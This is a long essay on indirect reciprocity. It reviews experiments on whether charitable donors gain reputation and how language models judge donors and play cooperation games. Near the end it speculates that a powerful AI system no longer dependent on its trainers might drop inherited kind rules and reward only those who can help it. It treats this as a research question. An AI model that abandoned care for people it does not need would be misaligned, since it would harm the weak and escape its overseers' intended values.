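A newborn would be in the worst position because, unlike anyone able to give, it could not regain a good name by helping somebody. Suppose that observers think well of anyone they see getting help and badly of anyone they see refused, and that donors help only people with good names. The newborn starts with a good name, so everybody who meets it intends to help, but 5% of intended help fails. After the first failure, observers think badly of the newborn, so the next donor refuses on purpose, and that refusal keeps its name bad. Nobody will help it by mistake, because mistakes in these models only turn help into refusal. After 14 meetings, the chance that the newborn still has a good name is slightly below half, and that chance keeps falling.

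This also makes it easy to obtain a pretext for not helping. The first donor to abandon such a person may lose her own good name, because the person still had one. Every later donor can then refuse and keep her good name under simple standing, and would lose it by helping under stern judging. If a group of agents all wanted to stop helping, only one of them would need to risk her good name.

Kobe University (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether people form reputations as the model assumes. Some evidence suggests that they often do the reverse. Glaubitz and Fu cite a "virtuous victims" effect, in which people think better of someone because he was the victim of a crime, and further research suggesting that manipulative people exploit it. Such sympathy would protect a neglected newborn's reputation. But a crime has a culprit to blame. When many people have each failed to help,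 it is less obvious whom to blame, and onlookers may be more likely to suppose that something is wrong with the person nobody helped.

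## Whether people reward help that cannot be repaid

A child who gets medicine from UNICEF will never do anything for the donor who paid for it, or for the people who saw the donation. To test whether the donor gains standing anyway, experimenters let people give to charity in public and then watch how others treat them. In most of these experiments, donors have gained something, though less than they gave.

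### Gifts to UNICEF

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck published the best-known of these experiments in 2002, and Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes it in full. Seventy-two students played in 12 groups of six, each with a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told what to do. Everyone had 35 German marks and a pseudonym. In each of 16 rounds, a player decided whether to pay 2.50 marks to give another group member 4 marks, and then whether to pay the same amount to give UNICEF 4 marks. Everyone could see both decisions on a screen, and a player deciding whether to help someone could look up that person's earlier decisions of both kinds.

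The planted player helped other members of the group every second time. He also gave to UNICEF in every round in six groups and never in the other six, so the two kinds of player differed only in their charitable giving.

| | Always gave to UNICEF | Never gave to UNICEF |
|---|---|---|
| Turns as recipient on which they got help | 70% | 48% |
| Votes in a later election, all six players together | 8 | 3 |

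Helping people who would never repay therefore raised a player's chance of being helped by 22 percentage points, too little to cover the cost. Being helped was worth 4 marks and a gift to UNICEF cost 2.50, so the increase would have had to be 62.5 points for players to break even. Over the whole game, the charitable players gave UNICEF 40 marks and received 12.80 marks more than the uncharitable ones, about a third of what they had given.

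Semmann notes that poor people abroad are equivalent to defectors in the game, because they are unlikely ever to help anyone in the group. If the students had seen them that way, a donor with a good reputation would have earned no credit for giving under any of the leading eight rules. Such donors did earn credit, so the students either judged them by the act alone or thought well of children who had never had a chance to give. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the recipients were always the same.

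The comparison rests on only 12 planted players and was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.033). However, ordinary players who gave more to UNICEF also got more help than one would predict from their gifts to the group.

After the last round, the experimenters unexpectedly asked everyone to vote in secret for a group member to represent them on the students' council. Players who had given more to UNICEF got more votes. Semmann suggests that charity did more for their political reputation than helping the group did, but the evidence for that comparison is weak. Votes were significantly linked to charity and not to help within the group, but this doesn't show that the two links differ in strength. The election does show that donors can be rewarded with votes as well as money. Helping a donor cost the other players 2.50 marks, whereas voting for her cost them nothing, and they had reason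 to want a representative who cared about other people.

Milinski writes in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that students in control groups gave UNICEF far less when nobody could see their gifts. Semmann's account of the experiment includes no such groups. Another experiment in Semmann's thesis compares visible and hidden contributions, but to a common pool that benefited the players themselves. Each player had two pseudonyms and used only one of them in the helping game. Players contributed much more to the pool under that pseudonym.

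### Volunteering in front of classmates

Bereczkei, Birkas and Kerekes ran an experiment in 2007 that did include a private condition. They studied 214 students at the University of Pécs in Hungary, in 18 seminar groups whose members had known one another for only a few months. The students named the three classmates they liked or respected most in various situations. Four to six weeks later, a representative of a real charity asked each seminar for volunteers to do three or four hours of work, such as caring for old people, providing health care for the homeless or looking after mentally handicapped children. In 10 groups, students volunteered by raising a hand and saying what they would do. In the other 8, they filled in a form that their classmates didn't see. Later in the same session, they answered the questions about their classmates again.

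In the public groups, 61 of 123 students volunteered, compared with 23 of 91 in the private groups. Volunteers in the public groups gained 1.84 points on the popularity score, while non-volunteers lost 0.68. In the private groups, volunteers gained 0.35 and non-volunteers 0.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The private groups help to rule out the possibility that kind students simply became more popular as their classmates got to know them, since the private volunteers should then have gained too. But in the public groups, students who saw a classmate raise her hand may have felt that they ought to do the same, so the extra volunteers may have been following an example as well as seeking approval. The students earned their popularity by offering to help, since the second survey took place before anyone had done any work. Bereczkei and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't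 measure whether the gain lasted or brought the volunteers anything else.

### Why observers give more to a donor

An observer might reward a donor because he thinks she deserves it, expects her to be trustworthy, or cares about the same cause. He might also want to even things out, since she now has less than someone who kept her money. Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013), in *Charitable Giving as a Signal of Trustworthiness*, designed an experiment to separate some of these reasons.

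Fehrler and Przepiorka paired 112 Zurich students, with one student in each pair observing the other. Of the 56 observed students, 42 could give 6 of their 16 Swiss francs to Amnesty International, the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières, and 26 did. The researchers did not ask the other 14 for a donation, and gave half of them 16 francs and half 10 francs, the amount a donor had left.

Each observer had 16 francs of his own and made decisions about all four kinds of partner in two games. In one, he could give his partner money but she could not give any back. In the other, she could send some back, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The table shows the average amount, in francs, that observers gave.

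| Partner | When she could give nothing back | When she could send money back |
|---|---|---|
| Donated, and has 10 left | 3.05 | 7.21 |
| Chose not to donate, and has 16 | 1.09 | 4.77 |
| Had no chance to donate, and has 16 | 1.68 | 6.63 |
| Had no chance to donate, and has 10 | 2.54 | 6.38 |

In the game where partners could give nothing back, observers gave donors 1.96 francs more than people who had refused to donate. About 0.86 of this compensated donors for being poorer, since observers gave that much more to partners who were poorer only because of the experimenters. Another 0.52 was a reward for donating. The remaining 0.59 was a penalty for refusing, because observers gave refusers less than equally rich partners who had never had the choice. Refusing a distant charity can therefore damage a person's reputation, although the penalty was small.

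When the partner could send money back, donors got 2.45 francs more than refusers, but Fehrler and Przepiorka attribute only about 0.45 of that to observers' trusting donors to return more. Donors did return more. An observer who sent all 16 francs got 21 back from the average donor and about 12 from the average refuser. The gap was smaller for smaller sums, and few of the differences were significant on their own. With the amounts they actually sent, observers made about 1 franc on a donor and lost a little on a refuser.

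Donors lost money in both games. When the partner could return nothing, a gift of 6 francs brought back about 2, again about a third. When the partner could return something, the donor received 2.45 francs more than a refuser but also sent more back, and ended up only about 1 franc ahead in the game itself, before subtracting the gift.

Fehrler and Przepiorka argue that this shortfall makes giving a reliable sign. As with the well-stocked villagers who fed beggars, giving is less of a sacrifice for the people worth choosing, here because they get satisfaction from it. A selfish person does better to keep his money as long as the reward is worth less than the gift.

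A reward that covers only part of the cost of helping will persuade some people who already care a little, but it gives a purely calculating agent no reason to help, which limits what reputation can do for the weak. In Zurich, however, each donor met only one observer, who dealt with her once. A good reputation that lasted for many later dealings could be worth more than the gift, but it would then attract selfish givers, and observers would learn less from it.

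### Sellers who give to charity

On the auction site eBay, a seller's reputation matters because buyers pay before they see the goods. From 2003 eBay let sellers pledge 10% or more of a sale to charity, and a non-profit company handled the payments. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, looked for sellers who had listed the same item several times with the same title and starting price but different shares going to charity. They found 22,610 such sets of listings by 5,015 sellers between 2004 and 2008. Because each set had the same seller and item, differences in the outcome were probably due to the pledge.

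Buyers preferred the charity listings, mainly when the seller was new. For the quarter of sellers with the least feedback from earlier buyers, pledging 10% raised the chance of a sale by 12 percentage points and the price by 4%. Pledging everything raised the chance by as much as 54 points and the price by 25%. For the quarter with the most feedback, the effects were less than a quarter as large.

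Elfenbein and colleagues explain this with a model in which buyers care only about what they get. The extra amount that a buyer will pay a charitable seller is

chance that an unchecked item fails × share of dishonest sellers among the rest × value of a working item.

Suppose a working item is worth $50 to the buyer, one in ten sellers who give nothing to charity is dishonest and never checks the goods, and unchecked items fail half the time. An item from a seller who gives nothing then has a 5% chance of being useless, so the buyer will pay $2.50 more to a seller whose charity pledge shows that he is honest. After one round of sales, half of the dishonest sellers have bad reviews. Only about one in nineteen of the remaining sellers who give nothing is dishonest, so the buyer will pay only about $1.30 more for a pledge. A pledge is worth most to a seller whom buyers know nothing else about,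 just as Zouma's treatment of his cat mattered more to his sponsors than to his club.

The data fit two other predictions of the model. The gain from a pledge didn't cover the donation, even for new sellers, so dishonest sellers had no reason to copy the pledge. Sellers who tied more of their listings to charity also got fewer complaints, so buyers were right to trust them.

But a buyer might also pay more because she likes the cause. In an earlier version of the study, *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace*, Elfenbein and colleagues found that charity listings by all sellers did better immediately after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast in August 2005. The hurricane probably didn't make charitable sellers more honest, so the rise suggests that buyers approved of the gift itself. Still, part of the buyer's money goes to the charity,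 so she may be making her own donation through the seller without thinking any better of him.

Semmann guessed that gifts to an organisation less trusted than UNICEF might raise a donor's standing less. eBay offers something close to a test, because some sellers promised donations that buyers couldn't verify. *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?*, a later paper by Elfenbein and colleagues, reports that listings with such promises in 2005 and 2006 were less likely to sell but fetched higher prices when they did. The drop in sales was concentrated in the months after the hurricane, when both kinds of charity listing became much more common. Sellers who made unverifiable promises also had lower ratings than those who made verifiable ones, so buyers had some reason to be wary.

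### A traveller with a record of hosting

In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) tested whether strangers will make a sacrifice for someone only because she has helped others, which the evidence from charities and eBay does not show. They used an online community whose members provide one another with a free service when they travel. They invented eight travellers, who differed in sex and in whether they were Dutch or Israeli. Every profile contained praise from other people, and half also showed that the traveller had provided the service to others.

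Van Apeldoorn and Schram sent 189 requests to members around the world. Members agreed at once to 27 of the 96 requests (28.1%) from travellers with a record of helping, and to 12 of the 93 (12.9%) from travellers without one. The effect didn't appear for every kind of traveller. Israeli women did slightly better without a record, though each of these subgroups contained only about 20 requests.

Van Apeldoorn and Schram's finding that members of a hospitality network favoured guests who had hosted others is some of the field evidence that indirect reciprocity has lacked. However, the people who had received the earlier help were ordinary travellers who could have hosted someone themselves. Van Apeldoorn and Schram also accept that members may have favoured former hosts because they trusted them more as guests, rather than to reward their kindness.

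### Help for outsiders

Helping distant strangers may also make a donor look disloyal to the people around her. Players in the UNICEF experiment didn't have to choose between the group and the charity, because they decided about each separately. Those who gave more to UNICEF gave neither more nor less to the group. A donor who had to refuse a classmate to give to UNICEF might have fared worse.

In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies by Baron and Szymanska, using 1,403 American participants and plans that reviewers had approved in advance. When participants imagined dividing money between charities that would do equal good, they favoured charities for children in their own country over charities for children elsewhere by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. If observers share this preference, a gift to foreign children may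 earn less credit than a gift at home, but Chan and Feldman did not ask participants what they thought of people who gave differently.

Another experiment from 2025, *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, replaced some of the people in a network with bots. A participant could give a token to a recipient, either in private or in view of an observer who might help the participant later. Being visible multiplied the odds of giving by about four, which would raise a 20% chance of giving to 50%. The odds of giving to a bot were only about a sixth of the odds of giving to a person, but the gap narrowed when an observer was watching. Participants may have expected some credit for helping a bot, although they may also have been more generous to everyone when someone could see them. Their giving can show what they expected, but not how much credit observers actually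 gave.

In the March 2026 experiment *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, participants learned that a donor had helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation, then decided whether to give to the donor. The donor and recipient both belonged either to the participant's own group or to a different one. The recipient's reputation affected participants' giving about equally either way, but this analysis was exploratory, and its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two cases. The result also concerns how people judge what happens within another group, not how they judge a member of their own group who helps an outsider.

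### When generosity brings no credit

Chan and Feldman's participants preferred to give anonymously, again by about half a standard deviation, although the researchers had expected them to prefer giving in public. The choice was hypothetical, so participants gave up no real recognition by choosing anonymity, but some real donors also give anonymously.

Raihani (2014), in *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting*, examined 3,816 gifts by individuals and families to 110 appeals on a British fundraising site. The site always showed the amount but let donors withhold their names. Only 4.6% did so, most often those whose gifts were among the smallest or largest for that appeal. Raihani suggests that people who gave a lot may have feared making others look mean or attracting envy of their wealth. The records don't include donors' reasons, so she couldn't test either explanation.

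In *No good deed goes unpunished*, Raihani and Power review why generosity can lower a person's standing. They think this happens mostly when observers suspect a selfish motive or feel that the generous act harms them.

Laboratory games provide the clearest evidence of resentment of generous people. Parks and Stone had groups contribute to a common fund and let players vote to expel members. Players expelled the most generous member about as often as the worst free-rider, even though they profited from that member's contributions. One explained, "He makes us all look bad." Meat-eaters' hostility to vegetarians, which Minson and Monin traced to the expectation of being judged, may have a similar source.

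The resentment seems to depend on competition. Raihani and Power report that outsiders who cannot contribute to the fund rarely punish a generous player. In another study, players punished generous members most when somebody was about to choose a partner from the group. So the people most likely to punish a donor are her peers, whose reputations suffer by comparison with hers.

Suspicion of motives works differently, because it can affect any observer. Raihani and Power list several things that reduce a donor's credit:

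- She advertises the gift herself.
- She gains money from the cause, or has a personal connection to it.
- She criticises other people's morals and then behaves badly.
- She chooses a charity for its cost-effectiveness instead of following her sympathy for the people it helps.

The last of these could be bad for the weak, since a donor who wants a good reputation may gain more by showing feeling than by finding out where her money would help most. But the evidence is mixed. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, people who checked how much good their help would do lost almost no trust, but Raihani and Power note that people think more highly of giving time than of giving money, even while recognising that money often achieves more.

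People may be less suspicious of poor givers. In one study that Raihani and Power describe, participants thought a donor with a low-status job was more sincere than a high-status donor who gave the same sum, or the same share of income. In Hackel and Zaki's games, however, the richer giver fared better. The two results are compatible if people admire the poor giver's character but prefer to deal with somebody who has more to give.

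Recipients can also be suspicious of help, particularly if the helper is stronger than they are. When researchers asked Israeli Arabs to imagine receiving help from Israeli Jews, participants tended to see it as a way of preserving the balance of power. An observer who sympathised with the recipients might take the same view and give the helper no credit.

### Stronger observers and dependent recipients

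The observers in these studies were fellow students, classmates, online buyers and members of a travel community. None of them was much stronger than the person they were judging, and no experimenter varied how strong they were. The Zurich game comes closest to having a strong observer judge a weak partner. In one condition, the observer controlled 16 francs and the partner could not help or harm him. He was also anonymous, so he had no reputation to protect. Observers still gave donors almost three times as much as they gave refusers, so some people reward kindness even when they need nothing from the person they reward.

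But the observer in that game had power for only one decision, about a few francs. Outside the game he was a student like his partner, and may well have admired the Red Cross as much as she did. We can't tell from the result whether he would still have cared about the donations if he had been far richer, or had never shared the donors' way of life.

The recipients were weak but did not depend on any one person for help. If a student in Hamburg refused to give to UNICEF, the children were no worse off, and other people could still give. A newborn alone with one nurse, or a farm animal with one owner, has nobody else. Observers may judge a refusal much more harshly in that case, since it does nearly as much damage as an attack. The Zurich observers did penalise people for refusing to donate, but only by about 0.59 francs out of 16, and those refusals left nobody without help. An experimenter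 could test this by telling some observers that only the refuser could have helped, and others that a hundred more people had the same chance to give.

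## Which rules AI systems apply when they judge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from human writing, so they may have picked up human ways of deciding who deserves a good reputation. Researchers can test a model's judgments more easily than a person's, because they can give the model the same story thousands of times and change one detail each time. The findings go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

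### Twenty-one models judge a donor

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short stories. In a typical story, the model knows Liam and Mei, and thought either well or badly of Mei when it last saw her deal with someone. Mei asks Liam for help, and he helps her or doesn't. The model must say whether its opinion of Liam is "good" or "bad". The stories varied in wording, kind of help and names, which suggested men and women from four parts of the world. The newest of the 21 models came out in early 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

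The models largely agreed on how to judge donors when the recipient had a good reputation. Nineteen of the 21 gave a good rating to practically every donor who helped, and 20 gave a bad rating to at least three quarters of those who refused. The exception on refusals was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that rated almost everybody good.

The models' judgments differed when the recipient had a bad reputation. The table covers nine of the models. The last two columns give the donor's credit for helping, which is the share of helpers the model rated good minus the share of refusers it rated good.

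| Model | Called good for helping a bad recipient | Called good for refusing a bad recipient | Credit, bad recipient | Credit, good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 3% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 31% | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 69% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
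| DeepSeek R1 | 84% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | −0.56 | 0.98 |

Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B mixed image scoring with shunning. Most other models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and within most families the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Among OpenAI's models, the credit given for helping a bad recipient fell from 0.69 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.31 in GPT-4o.

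In those families, the credit fell mainly because newer models excused refusals more often. They still gave high ratings to a donor who fed a beggar with a bad reputation, but they rated a donor who walked past him almost as highly.

On average, the 21 models gave about half as much credit for helping a bad recipient as for helping a good one. The Japanese participants in Yamamoto and colleagues' study gave between three sevenths and two thirds as much, so the models as a group judged these cases roughly as people do. Seventeen of the models gave more than one fifth of full credit for helping a bad recipient. In the running example, one fifth is the most that a simple stable rule can give.

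The kind of help affected the models' verdicts more than any other feature of the stories. Some stories described a concrete need, such as money for food, and explained that the recipient would gain more than the donor lost. In those stories, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a recipient with a bad reputation than in stories about an unspecified problem. This is the study's best evidence that models protect people in need, although a hungry person may be able to repay a meal later. Changing the characters' names to suggest a different gender or origin shifted the verdicts by up to about 10%. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

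Some figures are less reliable than they look because Pires and colleagues had to drop answers they could not read as "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge on so little information, especially when the donor had refused, so its score for donors who refused covers only the cases it judged.

### What would happen if people adopted these verdicts

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all take their opinions of one another from a language model. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people with good names, and people tend to copy those who are doing better. Help is worth five times its cost, and a small share of acts and verdicts go wrong. When everyone shares the same opinions, the share of meetings in which the donor helps depends heavily on the rule:

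| Assessment rule | Meetings in which the donor helps |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the models' rules fell between image scoring and simple standing, so they produced cooperation in 50% to 75% of meetings. Llama 3.3 70B did best. GPT-4o did worse than its treatment of bad recipients would suggest, because it approved of about one in five refusals to help good recipients, which let defectors keep good reputations.

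The rules ranked differently when each person kept a private opinion. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produced almost no cooperation, because disagreements spread as they did between Carol and David. Only rules close to image scoring sustained moderate cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule did about as well with private opinions as with shared ones. The drift towards simple standing therefore helps only when people share a common record, and otherwise does harm.

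This matters for the weak because, where people can't agree on who is bad, the rule that best sustains cooperation also rewards helping a person others despise. But the simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its answers, and nobody knows how far people would do that.

### The effect of one added sentence

Pires and colleagues also added a sentence to the stories for four of the models. In one version, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future, and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. All four models then moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's credit for helping a bad recipient rose from −0.08 to 0.43. In the simulation, if opinions are shared, image scoring produces less cooperation than the rules the model was moving away from.

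Other sentences had less predictable effects. When Pires and colleagues asked the models to consider what they would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 excused 84% of refusals to help a bad recipient, up from 53%, but Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 43% of donors who helped a good recipient, down from 85%. When the researchers asked each model what would happen if everybody judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B rated almost everyone bad, whatever they had done. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed under any of the instructions.

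So the rule a model applies depends partly on how someone words the question. A company that runs an AI system could greatly change the system's judgments with one line of text, for better or worse, and might do it without meaning to.

### Judging a member of a group

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September and December 2025. They replaced the donation game with a three-player game in which each player can pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally, so a player can't help one partner without also helping the other.

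Wei and colleagues first worked out which rules could sustain cooperation in such a game by checking all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. They found 128 that kept cooperation high even when the pool grew very little. Under all 128, everyone should contribute when both partners have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation should hold back, without being judged bad for it, when exactly one partner has a bad reputation.

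The second requirement harms anyone who shares a pool with someone in Ruth's position. If observers treat her inability to pay as a refusal, she gets a bad name, and a neighbour with a good name can then stop paying into any pool she belongs to. The third member loses the neighbour's contribution as well as Ruth's, so he has a reason to keep her out.

The two models judged by something close to image scoring instead of this rule. Wei and colleagues described each case to them 50 times, with neutral labels for the two actions, and asked whether the action was acceptable. Both models mostly approved of paying in and disapproved of holding back, whatever the partners' reputations. Wei and colleagues then added either a summary of what the leading eight rules have in common or a statement that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both models became more willing to approve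 of holding back, especially when both partners had bad reputations. When only one did, they still approved of it in only a minority of cases.

This seems to go against the drift that Pires and colleagues found, since these newer models were closer to image scoring by default than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro had been. But Pires and colleagues asked for an opinion of a person, while Wei and colleagues asked about an act, and people can answer those questions differently, as they did about the man who beat his girlfriend's cat. Wei and colleagues also set the randomness of the models' answers to its minimum, so 50 repetitions show how steady an answer is but add little evidence about how it would change with different wording.

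### Agents that play the game

A model has nothing at stake when it judges a story. Other researchers have had models play games in which each agent gains or loses points by helping.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, formed groups of 12 agents that all ran on the same model. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how many of its units to give up, and the recipient got twice as many. No two agents met more than once. The donor could see what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what share the partner in that exchange had given away before that, and so on for up to three steps. At the end, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations.

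On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. The Claude agents succeeded in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least half of its units on average, and in the other two it gave away 44% and 47%.

One strategy from Claude's tenth generation shows how such an agent used the record. It calculated the percentage of its units to give by adding 76% of the recipient's last gift, 19% of the gift made by that recipient's partner, 5% of the gift before that, and 19 percentage points. If the recipient's last gift and the earliest gift were both 40%, the agent would give her about 53% of its units if her partner had given 10%, and about 63% if her partner had given 60%. It therefore penalized recipients whose partners had given little. A rule of standing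 would do the reverse, since giving little to a stingy partner is easier to excuse than giving little to a generous one.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran donation games with agents on eight models and told each agent to pursue its own long-term gain. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did, but the recipient could then post a message about it to everyone. The paper proves that self-interested agents should always refuse to donate if there are no such messages. Messages make lasting cooperation possible if agents care enough about the future, which in the paper's running example means valuing a payoff in the next round at least a fifth as much as the same payoff now.

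Messages increased cooperation, as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues also found that models built for step-by-step reasoning followed the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models. The reasoning models tended to help only when a good name would bring a return, while chat models often helped even when it wouldn't. In games without messages, agents on GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, but two other chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, never helped.

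The proof is worrying for anyone who cannot speak. If the recipient were a newborn, nobody would post a message, and its donors would be playing the version of the game in which self-interested agents always refuse. Unless other agents treated silence as a bad sign, an agent that followed its incentives closely would refuse the newborn and help everyone who could complain. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, because every agent in their game could post.

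OpenAI's model came last in Vallinder and Hughes's ranking, but newer models have ranked differently. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four of them and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was more cooperative than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two players, so it tests direct reciprocity and has no third party.

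Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in populations of 12, with the more successful types replacing the others. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type narrowly won the other two. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and a tenth of moves went wrong, the aggressive type won between 52% and 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Because Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude to write for, these results partly measure how well each model writes an aggressive strategy rather than how aggressive the model is.

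### Asking models to think like cosmic citizens

If powerful observers are not human, how models judge when they set human concerns aside may matter more. The closest thing to a test of this is *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a March 2026 post whose experiment builds on Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host. "Ecl" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that in a vast universe an agent has reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

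The project page *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes an experiment in which six simulated delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the cosmic host, drew up guiding principles for a superintelligence. Some versions of the principles gave the host very little weight and others as much as 90%. The experimenter then gave various models, with or without these principles, 30 stories that drew on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each story, the model had to choose whether to put human welfare first, put reducing suffering first or follow the host's norms.

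Without the principles, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 chose the host's option in 3% to 7% of cases, GPT-5.1 and 5.4 in 0% to 11%, and Gemini 3 Pro in 18%. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly put human welfare first, and the GPT models put suffering first. Under principles that gave the host a weight of 90%, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose to 35%, while Claude Opus 4.6's changed by only 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further, by 25 points, under principles that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose as one would want all similar agents to choose. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaned less towards the host without the principles.

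In one story, running an engine caused trillions of simulated beings to suffer, and several models stopped choosing the host's option once they were given the principles. A version of Qwen3 argued that agents who accepted such suffering would destroy the basis for cooperating with similar agents elsewhere. This is close to Turchin's argument that powerful strangers would trust an AI more if it had been merciful. But the models had been instructed, through the principles, to put preventing severe suffering first, so the model was justifying something it had already been told to do.

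Most of these figures come from three runs, and language models wrote both the stories and the principles. In the stories, models chose what an AI should do, but were never asked to decide whether another agent deserved a good reputation. The results suggest that some models keep to human concerns even when told to think on a cosmic scale, but they don't show which assessment rule a model would apply based on those concerns.

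### The recipient nobody has tested

None of these tests includes a recipient who cannot repay. In the games, donors and recipients swap roles or every player moves. Pires and colleagues gave the recipient a past reputation, which suggests she has had chances to act, but they did not say whether she could help anyone in future.

Their stories would need only small changes to fill the gap. Each story would state whether the recipient could ever help anybody, whether she could tell others how the donor had treated her, and what name she had. Some recipients would have good names, some would have no record, and some would have bad names only because they had nothing to give when asked. The experimenter would then compute the credit for helping in each case. The main views predict different patterns:

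| Rule or view | Can repay, good name | Cannot repay, good name | Cannot repay, bad name from having nothing to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Help shows character | Small | Large | Large |
| Standing is kept among those who can repay | Large | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The last column would also show whether the model accepts an excuse. If the model restored the recipient's good name once told that she had nothing to give, her credit would match that in the middle column under any rule.

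A model gives up nothing when it labels an agent, so a second part should require a sacrifice. The model could play a game in which it must give up points to reward one of two agents, only one of which has fed a newborn. The experimenter could tell the model in some runs that it will need help later and in others that it never will. If the model stopped giving the reward when it would never need help, it would have been giving it for the sake of its reputation or future help. If it continued, it would be rewarding kindness without needing anything in return, as some of the Zurich students did.

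### Inherited rules and stronger systems

The models probably got their rules from human writing, because their average verdicts resemble people's and they are reluctant to excuse someone who refuses a hungry person. But models from the same company, trained on similar text, ended up with very different rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a credit of 0.60 for helping a bad recipient, while its Llama 3.3 70B gave −0.56. Pires and colleagues point out that developers did not design these rules, which are a by-product of training. A later change to the training could therefore alter them without anybody noticing.

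There are also reasons to expect a much stronger system to behave differently from the models in these tests. A model labeling a story neither gains nor loses by applying a human rule. When helping meant losing points, the reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested followed the payoffs more closely than the chat models did. If that tendency grows with ability, a strong system might still describe kindness to a newborn as good but not reward it, because the helper has nothing the system needs.

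That result is limited because Zhu and colleagues instructed their agents to be selfish. A system that followed that instruction more faithfully might also be better at following an instruction to be kind. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed when the experimenter gave it new principles, so training can make a model's priorities hard to change, at least with a page of text. Nobody has measured whether such priorities would last in a system that no longer depended on the people who trained it.

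## Which rule a powerful observer would choose

An AI system that no longer depended on anyone might keep judging others as it was trained to, or it might switch to another rule. Agents can acquire an assessment rule in three ways. They can inherit it, as people inherit sympathy from their ancestors and language models absorb verdicts from human writing. Competition can spread it, if agents who use it do better than others and the others copy them. Or an agent can work out how much each rule would benefit it and choose one.

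An inherited rule can survive without benefiting the agent that holds it. An agent that cares about newborns for their own sake has a reason to go on caring, because newborns would be worse off if it stopped. Miller and colleagues expect a dominant AI to keep its original goals, and that would include kind ones. A model that condemns cruelty only because human texts condemn it has less reason to keep doing so. Language models' verdicts already shift with the wording of the question.

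### How rules compete

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model how rules for judging others spread. They divide a large population into two groups. Members of each group gossip and so agree about everyone's reputation, but the two groups judge separately and may use different rules. Each player plays the donation game with everyone in both groups and helps only those her own group considers good. From time to time a player compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen player, and if he earns more, she is likely to join his group and adopt its opinions and rule.

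A group attracts members if they help one another often, and if they get more help from the other group than they give it. When the two groups are equally large, the first one grows if

(b − c)(s₁ − s₂) + (b + c)(o₁ − o₂) > 0,

where s₁ is the share of its own members of whom the first group thinks well, o₁ is the share of its members of whom the second group thinks well, and s₂ and o₂ are the same shares for members of the second group.

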